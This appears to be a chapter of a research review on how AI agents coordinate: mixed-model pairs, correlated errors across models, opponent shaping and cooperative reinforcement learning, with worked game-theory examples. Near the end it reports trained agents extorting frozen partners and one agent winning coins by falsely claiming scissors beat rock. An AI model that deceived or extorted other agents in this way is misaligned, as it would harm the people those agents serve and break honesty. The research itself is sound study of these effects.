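In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the charging-point problem on a larger scale. Two agents had ten steps to clear eight targets, such as coloured balls. At each step, both agents chose a target at the same time, without sending messages. A ball counted in the dividing task only if exactly one agent picked it, and in the meeting task only if both picked it at once. The two agents always succeeded or failed together, although the researchers call the dividing task competitive.

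If nothing distinguishes two copies, they choose from the same probabilities and collide on the first step at least one time in eight. Their chance of dividing all eight balls without a single collision is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27

A common remedy is for each agent to predict what its partner will do and respond to that, an approach known as theory of mind. But copies tend to make the same prediction, so if each expects the other to take the red ball, both switch to blue and collide again. In the dividing task, agents predicted their partner's choice correctly only about 30% of the time, compared with more than 90% in the meeting task, where they did well even without predicting.

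Yuan and colleagues' method, Theory of Scene, adds instructions that tell each agent to decide whether the task requires the agents to meet, divide the targets or take turns, and whether their roles already determine who does what. Each agent then works out a division of labour for the whole team and takes the part that goes with its role, such as "leader" or "follower". In the dividing task, the success rate rose from 73% with ordinary theory of mind to 99% with Theory of Scene.

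The method still depends on some difference between the agents. With identical role descriptions and no randomness in their output, two copies using Theory of Scene succeeded in only 0.7% of dividing tasks. Naming them "A0" and "A1" raised the success rate to 92.7%, and naming them "leader" and "follower" raised it to 100%. Without distinct labels, making their output more random never raised the rate above 13%.

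### When an unlike partner helps

Yuan and colleagues also paired Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B with Google's Gemma-4-26B. The table shows success rates for four of the methods they tested, with standard errors of up to about four percentage points. "Avoid arbitrary conventions" is a version of the check that Hayler and colleagues proposed for the Cat and Dog game.

| Method used by both agents | Task | Two Qwen | Two Gemma | One of each |
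|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | Divide | 41% | 49% | 53% |
| Predict the partner | Divide | 73% | 67% | 79% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | Divide | 57% | 94% | 87% |
| Theory of Scene | Divide | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose directly | Meet | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Predict the partner | Meet | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | Meet | 67% | 91% | 77% |
| Theory of Scene | Meet | 100% | 100% | 100% |

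The researchers compared Theory of Scene with six other methods. For five of them, the mixed pair divided the targets more successfully than either same-model pair. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but they are in the direction the charging-point formula predicts. The formula also predicts a loss for mixed pairs in the meeting task. The evidence for that is weaker, because the mixed pairs always scored between the two same-model pairs.

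A different but less capable partner helps less. When the researchers paired Qwen3.5-35B with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, none of the six methods significantly outperformed two copies of the larger model across all tasks combined. Both models come from Alibaba, so this pairing does not test models from different developers.

One provider can create useful differences between agents without using a second model. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B succeeded in 41% of dividing tasks when both chose directly and 73% when both predicted their partner's choice. When one chose directly and the other predicted, they succeeded in 97% or 74%, depending on which role each had. In the meeting task, these mixed pairs did somewhat worse than two copies that both chose directly.

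Agents can also see the same scene differently. When one agent received the list of targets in reverse order, the success rate of pairs that chose directly rose from 41% to 95% in the dividing task and fell from 97% to zero in the meeting task. This happened because each agent tended to start at the top of its own list. Theory of Scene still succeeded in 93% of meeting tasks, often because both agents sorted the names alphabetically. Agents from two companies could easily receive the same options in different orders.

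A company could benefit from Theory of Scene even if its partner did not adopt it. Agents using the method succeeded 97–98% of the time with partners that chose directly or used prediction, although both agents in those pairs ran the same model. All these pairings tested different models or ways of reasoning, but the agents always shared one goal, so none tested how agents with different owners would coordinate.

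### When variety does not help

In the dividing task, almost any difference between two agents helps, because it makes them less likely to pick the same ball. Other tasks require differences of a particular size. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies a game in which each player secretly submits a number and the group tries to make the total match a hidden target. Players cannot talk or see each other's numbers. After each round, they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games they also learn by exactly how much. They have 15 rounds to succeed.

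Suppose the target is 70 and two players both start at 25, so the total is too low by 20. If each adds the full 20, the total jumps to 90. If each then subtracts 20, it drops back to 50, and they can continue like this until the game ends. They would succeed at once if each corrected half of the error, or if one corrected all of it while the other kept still. In general, if the players correct shares s₁ and s₂ of the error,

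next error = current error × (1 − s₁ − s₂)

The players' shares of the correction have to add up to 1. If one player corrects everything and the other corrects half, the pair still overshoots, reaching 80, even though the two players behave differently.

Maini and colleagues tested groups of 2 to 17 players, matched to groups of people in an earlier study. The mixed groups combined DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, or two of these in pairs. The table shows the share of games that groups of two or three solved. The same-model figures are for prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

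| Group | Told the size of the error | Told only too high or too low |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 86% |
| Copies of DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 93% |
| Copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 70% |
| Copies of Llama 3.3 | 41% | 68% |
| Mixed models | 14% | 80% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that mixing models made behaviour more varied but did not improve performance. When players knew the size of the error, mixed groups did much worse than any of the same-model groups, and mixed groups of four or more failed every game. When players knew only the direction of the error, small mixed groups performed in the middle of the range.

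Human players often solved the problem by not changing their numbers. In the largest groups, 19% kept the same number for an entire game when they were told the size of the error, which left fewer people to coordinate. None of the language-model players did this. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model to change its number less often, and its copies tended to do best when they kept the same number some of the time but not always. A provider can tune its own agents this way, but the right setting depends on how the rest of the group reacts, which the provider cannot control when other companies supply the other agents.

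This game tests mixed groups of models from different developers, but not agents with different owners, since all the agents have the same target. The models are also old, dating from around the end of 2024.

### Errors that models share

Mixing models helps most when they make different mistakes, but models from different developers often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%.

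Models from the same developer were more likely to give the same wrong answer, but accuracy mattered more. According to Kim and colleagues' statistical model, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A common developer adds about two percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%, even if they come from different companies. Buying the best model from each of two providers may therefore bring less variety than buyers expect.

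More recent work finds similarly modest differences between developers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the models always fail on the same questions. On a broad set of questions, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also gave a set of mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. On 5.2% of the problems, all 67 models failed, so even a system that always picked the best of their answers would get those problems wrong.

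Using different models does help compared with asking one model repeatedly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners a city might have. The errors of repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, and those of different models 0.59. If every pair among N estimates has correlation r, then averaging them is worth

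N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent estimates. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so the gain came from changing the model and not from changing the developer.

The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. People's errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

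Lower correlation between models doesn't always mean fewer shared mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim.

Comparing how models write may be a better way to choose a varied team. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how much structure their responses shared. Models whose responses had less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. When teams of five voted, those chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable teams. The method needs only the agent's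 responses, so a company could apply it to a rival's agent.

All these studies compare different models, and most include models from several developers. None tests models working for different owners, because every model's only task is to give the right answer.

### Why similar agents search the same places

Shared errors matter for exploration because an agent's estimates influence what it tries. If two agents both wrongly rate an option as poor, neither tries it and neither gets the result that would correct the mistake. Suppose each overlooks a good option 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both overlook it 9% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.5, the figure is

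0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195

or almost 20%. Adding a second agent then protects against a missed opportunity much less than it seems to.

The studies of shared errors did not observe agents searching, but research on scientific ideas comes closer. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and reported that hypotheses from different providers' models were nearly as similar to each other as repeated answers from one model. On one set of papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

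People seem to search more widely than AI agents do. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with five language models and five kinds of agent software. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same research areas and stayed closer to the agents' starting literature than later human work did.

Different models may still find a wider range of solutions if they share their results. *DEI* (2026) describes a system in which several models add solutions to a shared archive that keeps good examples of many types. Each model tends to fill a different part of the archive at first, and the others can then build on solutions they would not have produced themselves.

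Copies of one model can spread out too if they can see where the others are looking. Anthropic gave 45 copies a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The copies built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. A group running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), while copies working alone in assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the assigned parts, and inside those parts the two approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the way Anthropic organised the search made a large difference to what the same model found.

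Copies sometimes chose similar projects when they could pick their own. When Anthropic asked a group of copies to work together and each create something impressive, more than half chose to make either a program that renders realistic images or a compiler that can compile itself. Copies with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

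## Agents trained against many kinds of partner

A provider can choose the partners its agent trains with, though not the outside agents it will later meet. Developers of game-playing programs often train them with varied teammates. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes several such methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, in which an agent learns to play well with partners saved at different stages of their own training.

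Those teammates may be clumsy, but they share the agent's goal and so gain nothing by cheating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google with varied partners in a game that rewards cheating. The agents learned to cooperate even though each tried only to maximise its own score.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

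In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 each | Agent −1, partner 2 |
| Agent defects | Agent 2, partner −1 | 0 each |

With these payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 2. Over many rounds,

average score = 2 × (partner's cooperation rate) − (own cooperation rate)

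In a single round defecting always saves 1, so two self-interested players both defect and score 0. Over 100 rounds, cooperating can pay if it makes the partner cooperate more later. Suppose the partner reacts only to the agent's last move, and cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and b after it defects. Cooperating costs 1 now and brings in an extra 2 × (a − b) next round, so it pays when

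a − b > 0.5

The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. For tit-for-tat, a − b is 1, so the best reply is to cooperate. If a partner ignores what the agent does, a − b is 0 and the best reply is to defect.

### Who the agents practised with

Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew every probability at random between 0 and 1. Among random partners that react only to the agent's last move, one in eight would make cooperation worthwhile.

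An agent could see all the moves and scores so far in the current game but not who its partner was, so it had to infer the partner's strategy from the partner's moves. Training changed the agent's weights only between games. During a game, a small neural network kept a running summary of earlier rounds, which influenced the agent's next move. Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning, and large language models do something similar when they respond to what came earlier in a conversation.

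An agent can lose points by testing its partner's strategy. A partner that always cooperates looks the same as tit-for-tat until the agent defects. If the agent defects once and then cooperates, tit-for-tat retaliates once, and the agent scores 2 and −1 instead of 1 and 1, a loss of 1 point. If the partner doesn't retaliate, the agent can defect for the other 98 rounds and finish with 99 more points than if it had always cooperated. The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting a partner that always cooperates is above 1%. An agent that never meets such a partner in training has no reason to learn the test.

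Weis and colleagues used two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, makes an agent more likely to repeat moves that earn more than expected. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), their own method, trains a network to predict how the game will continue, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours moves that do well in the simulation. On average over ten runs, agents from the mixed pool came to cooperate with each other under both methods.

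### How mutual pressure led to cooperation

To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify each strategy during a game and settle on the best reply.

They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent does whatever pays best, so its partner can influence it by changing what pays. Suppose the new agent cooperates 60% of the time after the frozen agent cooperates and never after it defects. The frozen agent's choices are worth

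always cooperate: 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2

always defect: 2 × 0 − 0 = 0

The frozen agent does better by cooperating every time, which gives the new agent 2 × 1 − 0.6 = 1.4 a round, more than the 1 it would get from fair cooperation. Game theorists call this extortion. In the experiment, the new agent learned to extort the frozen one and earned about 0.9 a round when both used PPI and about 1.25 when both used A2C.

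Finally, the researchers trained two extorting agents together. If both kept to the 60% rule, each would cooperate less often than the other just had, until neither cooperated and both scored 0. Either could do better by cooperating more, because the other would still reward cooperation. In the experiment, both PPI agents became more cooperative, although in principle one could have given in while the other went on extorting. They did so first within a game, as each responded to the other, and then across games, as training reinforced the moves that had scored well. Pairs trained with A2C also moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection.

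The mixed pool produces all these pressures at once. An agent benefits from adapting to the fixed partners, and because it adapts, other learning agents have a reason to put pressure on it.

### Training without varied partners

When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so that learning agents met only each other, both training methods (A2C and PPI) ended in mutual defection. The A2C comparison changed only the pool of partners, but for PPI they also replaced the games used for initial training with random moves.

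Mutual defection also returned when the researchers kept the varied pool but told agents at the start of each game who they faced. An agent received either the fixed partner's probabilities or a signal that its partner was another learner. It no longer had to infer its partner's type, so it could learn one way of playing with learners and another with fixed partners. Agents probably defected because they stopped adapting to other learners, which left those learners unable to influence them.

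*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) also reports that identity information hindered cooperation, in a setting where agents could choose their partners. Cooperative agents had to learn to protect themselves from many partners, while a defector could profit by learning to exploit one. Agents relied less on identity when they could see more of each other's past actions.

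A provider could easily label its own copies during training, since it knows which agents they are. These results suggest that the labels could do harm if the copies have separate rewards.

An earlier study from the same Google team, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), also found that cooperation depended on a mixed pool. The pool combined two kinds of learner. "Naive" agents treated their partner as fixed and updated their weights after each batch of games, while "learning-aware" agents saw many games in a row and could observe how a partner changed. Learning-aware agents extorted naive ones and cooperated with each other, but they defected when the researchers removed the naive agents. The 2026 study simplified this design, because an agent that adapts during a game can take the naive learner's place.

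### Assuming how a partner learns

Both studies build on opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its actions will change what its partner learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' weights, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase

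V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

A LOLA learner assumes that its partner is about to take one learning step, and changes θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

The gradient is the direction in which changing θ₂ raises the partner's reward fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Since V₂ also depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can change its behaviour so that the partner's next step benefits the LOLA agent. For example, it can reward cooperation so that its partner learns to cooperate more.

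In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs of ordinary learners. They averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 for full cooperation, while ordinary learners averaged −1.98, close to the −2 for mutual defection.

To calculate Δθ₂, an agent needs its partner's weights, reward, learning rule and step size. A provider that trains both agents has all of these, but a competing provider would normally have none. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the partner's weights from its behaviour. In their game, two agents collect coloured coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Agents with access to the weights took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that used estimates and the 50% expected from picking up coins indiscriminately.

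The assumed learning rule can also be wrong. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, point out that two LOLA agents misjudge each other because each assumes the other is an ordinary learner. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), LOLA can fail because each agent presses ahead, expecting its partner to give way. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs cooperated when LOLA looked a few learning steps ahead, but did badly when it looked many steps ahead, because both agents tried to extort each other. Willi and colleagues' method makes the two agents' assumptions agree, but still requires the partner's weights and rewards.

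Agents from different providers may not learn at the same time either. If a partner's weights stay frozen until its next release, Δθ₂ is zero and a LOLA agent tries to influence a learning step that doesn't happen. The agents in Weis and colleagues' study don't need to assume a learning rule, because they respond to the moves they see.

### Language models that learn from each other

VentureBeat called the agents in Weis and colleagues' experiments language models, but they were small recurrent networks that could only cooperate or defect. Alexander Meulemans, a co-author, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same effect in language models with standard reinforcement learning, by varying the partners' prompts, fine-tuning or underlying policies.

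The closest experiment with language models comes from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025). It used standard reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, and all of the models became greedy.

In one of the games, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on their rock-paper-scissors hands, and each player sees only its own hand. They exchange messages, then each states how many coins it wants. If both ask for all ten, they split the coins evenly and average (5 × 10 + 5 × 1) / 2 = 27.5 each. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, they average 50 each. The greedy agents reported their hands honestly and then asked for all ten coins.

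Piche and colleagues compared these agents with others trained to maximise the two players' combined reward, and with agents trained using Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. In simplified form, Advantage Alignment strengthens or weakens each move according to

own advantage + β × (sum of own recent advantages) × (partner's advantage)

An advantage is how much better a move turned out than expected, and β sets how much the partner's result counts. Training reinforces moves that help the partner if recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and moves that hurt the partner if those rounds have gone badly. The table shows average scores in the coin game, all from versions of Qwen-2.5-7B.

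| First agent and second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined reward and combined reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined reward and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and combined reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training agents on a common objective works almost perfectly when one provider supplies both, but an agent trained this way earns only 17.5 against a greedy outsider. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gain less when paired with copies of themselves but are better protected against outsiders. However, the training uses both agents' advantages, which competing providers would have to share. Two of the eight training runs also ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3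 7B, failed.

Piche and colleagues also had their agents practise against saved earlier versions of themselves. Without the Advantage Alignment term, this did not prevent greed, and the average score in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0, the score for constant defection. Earlier versions of one agent vary much less than random strategies, so the result doesn't contradict Weis and colleagues. It shows that a provider can't rely on earlier versions of its own agent for useful variety.

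A language model can also shape another model's learning without seeing that model's weights. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) paired two copies of the small model Gemma-2-2b. One updated its weights after every 20-round game, while the other, the shaper, updated only after five games and so learned from how its partner changed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10. The partner could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting.

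In a stag hunt, by contrast, shaping helped both players. Two ordinary learners usually settled on hares and averaged 1.30 each, but when one player was a shaper, both hunted the stag and averaged 3.96. An agent that keeps learning from its encounters can therefore gain or lose, depending on what the other provider trained its agent to do.

### Whether language models adapt to their partners

Weis and colleagues expect their result to extend to large models because these already learn in context and are trained on varied data. But existing models don't always use information about a partner in the way the result would require. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several open models with people, who cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated at high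 rates in both cases, and Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed.

A longer record of past moves can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, answering without step-by-step reasoning, cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round but 25% of the time when it could see 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time at every record length tested.

Training against other models can improve an agent's inferences about other players. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained agents on games such as Avalon, in which players have secret roles. The agents became better at working out roles from discussion and predicting what others would do. They learned to influence other players' decisions when they were specifically rewarded for it.

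Copies of one model might cooperate without inferring anything from past moves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the theory behind PPI, describes agents that use their own plans to predict similar agents. If a partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability s, cooperating has an expected score of 2s − 1 and defecting has an expected score of 2 × (1 − s). An agent that reasons this way therefore cooperates when s > 0.75. This reasoning is invalid in classical game theory because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

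*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was to them, and the effect on cooperation varied sharply between models. Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

### Partners outside the training pool

Weis and colleagues chose the whole pool themselves, and each fixed strategy remembered only one round. Such a strategy cannot cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect in the last. Gemini 3 Pro tended to follow the same pattern in Affonso's shorter games, cooperating until the final round. Weis and colleagues also didn't pair agents from separate training runs, or an A2C agent with a PPI agent. Either pairing would have been closer to an encounter between agents from two providers. *CooT*, which presents a method for adapting to new teammates in context, observes that agents trained on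 varied populations often lack an efficient way to adapt to partners unlike those in training.

The game also makes a partner's behaviour unusually easy to read, because both players know the payoffs and see every move correctly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on and average 0.5 a round instead of 1. An agent that gets an unexpected bill, like the shopper's agent in the headphones example, may not even know whether its partner defected.

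An agent may also become easier to exploit once its provider stops training it. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, a new agent learned to extort one that could adapt within a game but whose weights were frozen. They did not run this test on agents trained in the full mixed pool. A rival could extort a deployed agent in the same way if it could play against that agent often enough. Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. The trained agent learned to win more coins, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. An agent trained the same way against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead.

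## Learners whose experiments disturb one another

Learning agents can miss a good result even when they all receive the same reward. Each agent has to experiment to find out what its actions are worth, but that depends on what its partner does, and the partner is experimenting too. This is another case of non-stationarity, like the earlier example in which a newcomer crowded one agent's courier.

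The standard example is the climbing game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Two agents each choose an action at the same time, and the two choices together select a cell in a payoff table. Both agents receive the number in that cell. Neither knows the table at first.

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
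|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

### Why random trials point away from the best action

Both agents do best by choosing A. But suppose the second agent is still trying its actions at random. The first agent's average results are then

A: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3

B: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.7

C: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.7

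The first agent therefore drops A and moves to C. The second agent's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so it moves to C as well. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. According to *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it occurs when the actions that lead to a worse outcome earn a higher average reward when the partner chooses arbitrarily.

When both agents choose C, the reward is 5. The first agent discovers that switching to B raises it to 6, and the second then finds that switching to B too raises it to 7. The reward stops rising there, because an agent that switches to A alone brings it down to −30. Game theorists call such a point an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can improve the result by changing only its own action.

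Occasional experiments don't help much. If each agent tries A in 5% of rounds and otherwise chooses B, they try it together only once in 400 rounds on average. An agent's trials of A average 0.05 × 11 − 0.95 × 30 = −28, so A looks terrible. For A to look better than B, the partner would have to choose A about 47% of the time. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a milder game in which the agents receive 3 if both choose A and −6 if only one does. The partner must still choose A 40% of the time, but a partner choosing randomly among three actions would choose it only 33% of the time.

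Experiments also damage what the agents have already achieved. While the first agent tries A in 5% of rounds, the second agent's choices are worth

B: 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 30 = 5.15

C: 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.7

The second agent now does better by going back to C, and the usual reward falls from 7 to 6. Trying A in more than one round in 31 is enough to cause this. Claus and Boutilier showed that agents that gradually stop experimenting will almost surely settle on an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

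### Learning from the partner's choices

The agents so far are what Claus and Boutilier call independent learners. An independent learner keeps one estimate for each of its own actions and ignores its partner:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

A joint-action learner keeps an estimate for each of the nine combinations and counts how often its partner has chosen each action. It then works out

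value of A = sum over the partner's actions of (estimated chance of that action) × (estimated reward for A with that action)

This agent can discover that A with A yields 11. But if it has seen its partner choose B 95% of the time, it still estimates the value of A at about −28, the same as the independent learner does. In a simpler game, where matching choices earned 10 and mismatched choices earned nothing, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly sooner than independent ones. A long record can even slow them down, because after the partner changes, they need many new observations to outweigh the old ones.

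A joint-action learner also has to see what its partner did, which may be impossible when the partner is another provider's agent. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. With three actions each, two agents have nine joint actions and ten agents have 59,049. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that, in a many-player version of the climbing game, a network could not learn the values of all the joint actions in the training time available.

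### What a single designer can do

A developer that controls both agents during training can try all nine combinations of actions, find the one that scores 11, and tell both agents to choose A. This works only if the partner has the same training. Suppose one provider's agents learn A this way, while another's learn independently and settle on B. Two agents from the first provider score 11 together and two from the second score 7, but a mixed pair scores −30.

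Central training doesn't help automatically. A common design gives each agent a critic, a second network that scores the agent's actions during training and takes all the agents' actions as input. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the climbing game to show that such a critic gives an agent the same learning signal, on average, as a critic that takes only that agent's actions as input. The critic can learn that the reward is 11 when both agents choose A, but each agent has to choose without knowing its partner's choice. Training therefore averages over everything the partner does, and A still gets a low average score.

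Sharing parameters, so that both agents run one network and update it together, can lead to a lower reward. Suppose both copies choose C, and the network shifts slightly towards B. When this changes the choices in a round, usually only one copy switches. The reward is then 6 or 0, depending on which copy switched, so it averages 3, compared with 5 when both choose C. The network moves back to C and never reaches the 7 that independent learners find. Giving the copies different role labels solves this, because the network can then change one role at a time. A provider can share parameters with an outside agent only if that agent's provider agrees.

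Agreed exploration phases work better. If both agents take their experiments from the same list of random numbers, they always try the same action together, so they see only rewards of 11, 7 and 5, and choose A. One agent can also try to move the pair to A on its own by choosing A for many rounds in a row. A partner that is still learning finds that B now yields −30, C yields 0 and A yields 11, so it should eventually follow. Each round at −30 instead of 7 loses 37, and each later round at 11 instead of 7 gains 4, so it takes more than nine good rounds to make up for each bad one. If the other provider has frozen its agent until the next release, the partner cannot follow and the losses are never recovered.

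### Learning optimistically

Another approach is to discount bad results, on the assumption that they come from the partner's experiments. In distributed Q-learning, an agent only raises its estimates, so its estimate for each action ends up at the best reward that action has ever produced. Hysteretic learning also lowers estimates, but more slowly than it raises them. The table gives the first agent's estimates when its partner chooses at random. The last column assumes the agent raises its estimates ten times as fast as it lowers them.

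| Action | Plain average | Best result so far | Slow to lower estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | 11 | 6.7 |
| B | −5.7 | 7 | 4.8 |
| C | 1.7 | 5 | 4.2 |

Both kinds of optimism put A first for both agents. Lenient learning, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, often ignores bad results for actions the agent has rarely tried and gives them more weight as the agent gains experience. Optimism also works with neural networks. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that optimistic updates reached the best outcome in the climbing game, while the ordinary version of the same method reached a worse one.

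Optimism can mislead learners when rewards are partly random. If an action gives a reward of 20 once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing, distributed Q-learning would keep estimating its value at 20. *SCC-rFMQ Learning in Cooperative Markov Games with Continuous Actions* (2018) notes that this method finds the best policy when rewards are fixed but may fail when they vary by chance.

If only one agent is optimistic, the result depends on its partner. An ordinary learner can adapt to the optimist, which keeps choosing A. But if the partner always chooses B, the optimist will receive −30 forever, because it never lowers its estimate of A.

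Two optimistic learners can also fail to coordinate. Claus and Boutilier tested a game in which two agents could score 10 by both choosing the same one of two options, but received a penalty of 10 if they chose different ones. Purely optimistic agents did badly because each rated both options at 10 and ignored which one its partner was likely to choose. When agents multiplied each option's optimistic value by the estimated chance that their partner would match it, they reached one of the two best outcomes every time.

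All these methods assume that the partner has the same goal. Friend-or-Foe Q-learning makes the assumption explicit by treating the partner as either a friend, who chooses whatever is best for both, or a foe, who chooses whatever is worst for the agent. In the climbing game, an agent that assumes a friend chooses A, and one that assumes a foe chooses C, which never gives a reward below 0. If the two agents make opposite assumptions, they both get 0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the method requires knowing beforehand which kind of partner the agent faces.

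### Two agents and two channels

In the climbing game the agents have to choose the same action, but in other settings they have to choose different ones. One such setting is the multi-player bandit problem, where agents that pick the same option at the same time collide and earn nothing. Much of the research concerns radio devices looking for a free channel. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes a trial in Rennes, France, where one learning device needed only 129 transmissions to reach twice the success rate of devices that chose channels at random. The problem becomes harder when the other devices are learning too.

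Suppose channel 1 delivers a message 90% of the time and channel 2 delivers it 60% of the time. Two agents on different channels deliver an average of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 messages a round. If both choose the better channel, neither message gets through, and identical agents are especially likely to both choose it. Copies of UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that favours options it has tried less often, do well on average when they share a set of channels, but in some runs their regret grows in proportion to time.

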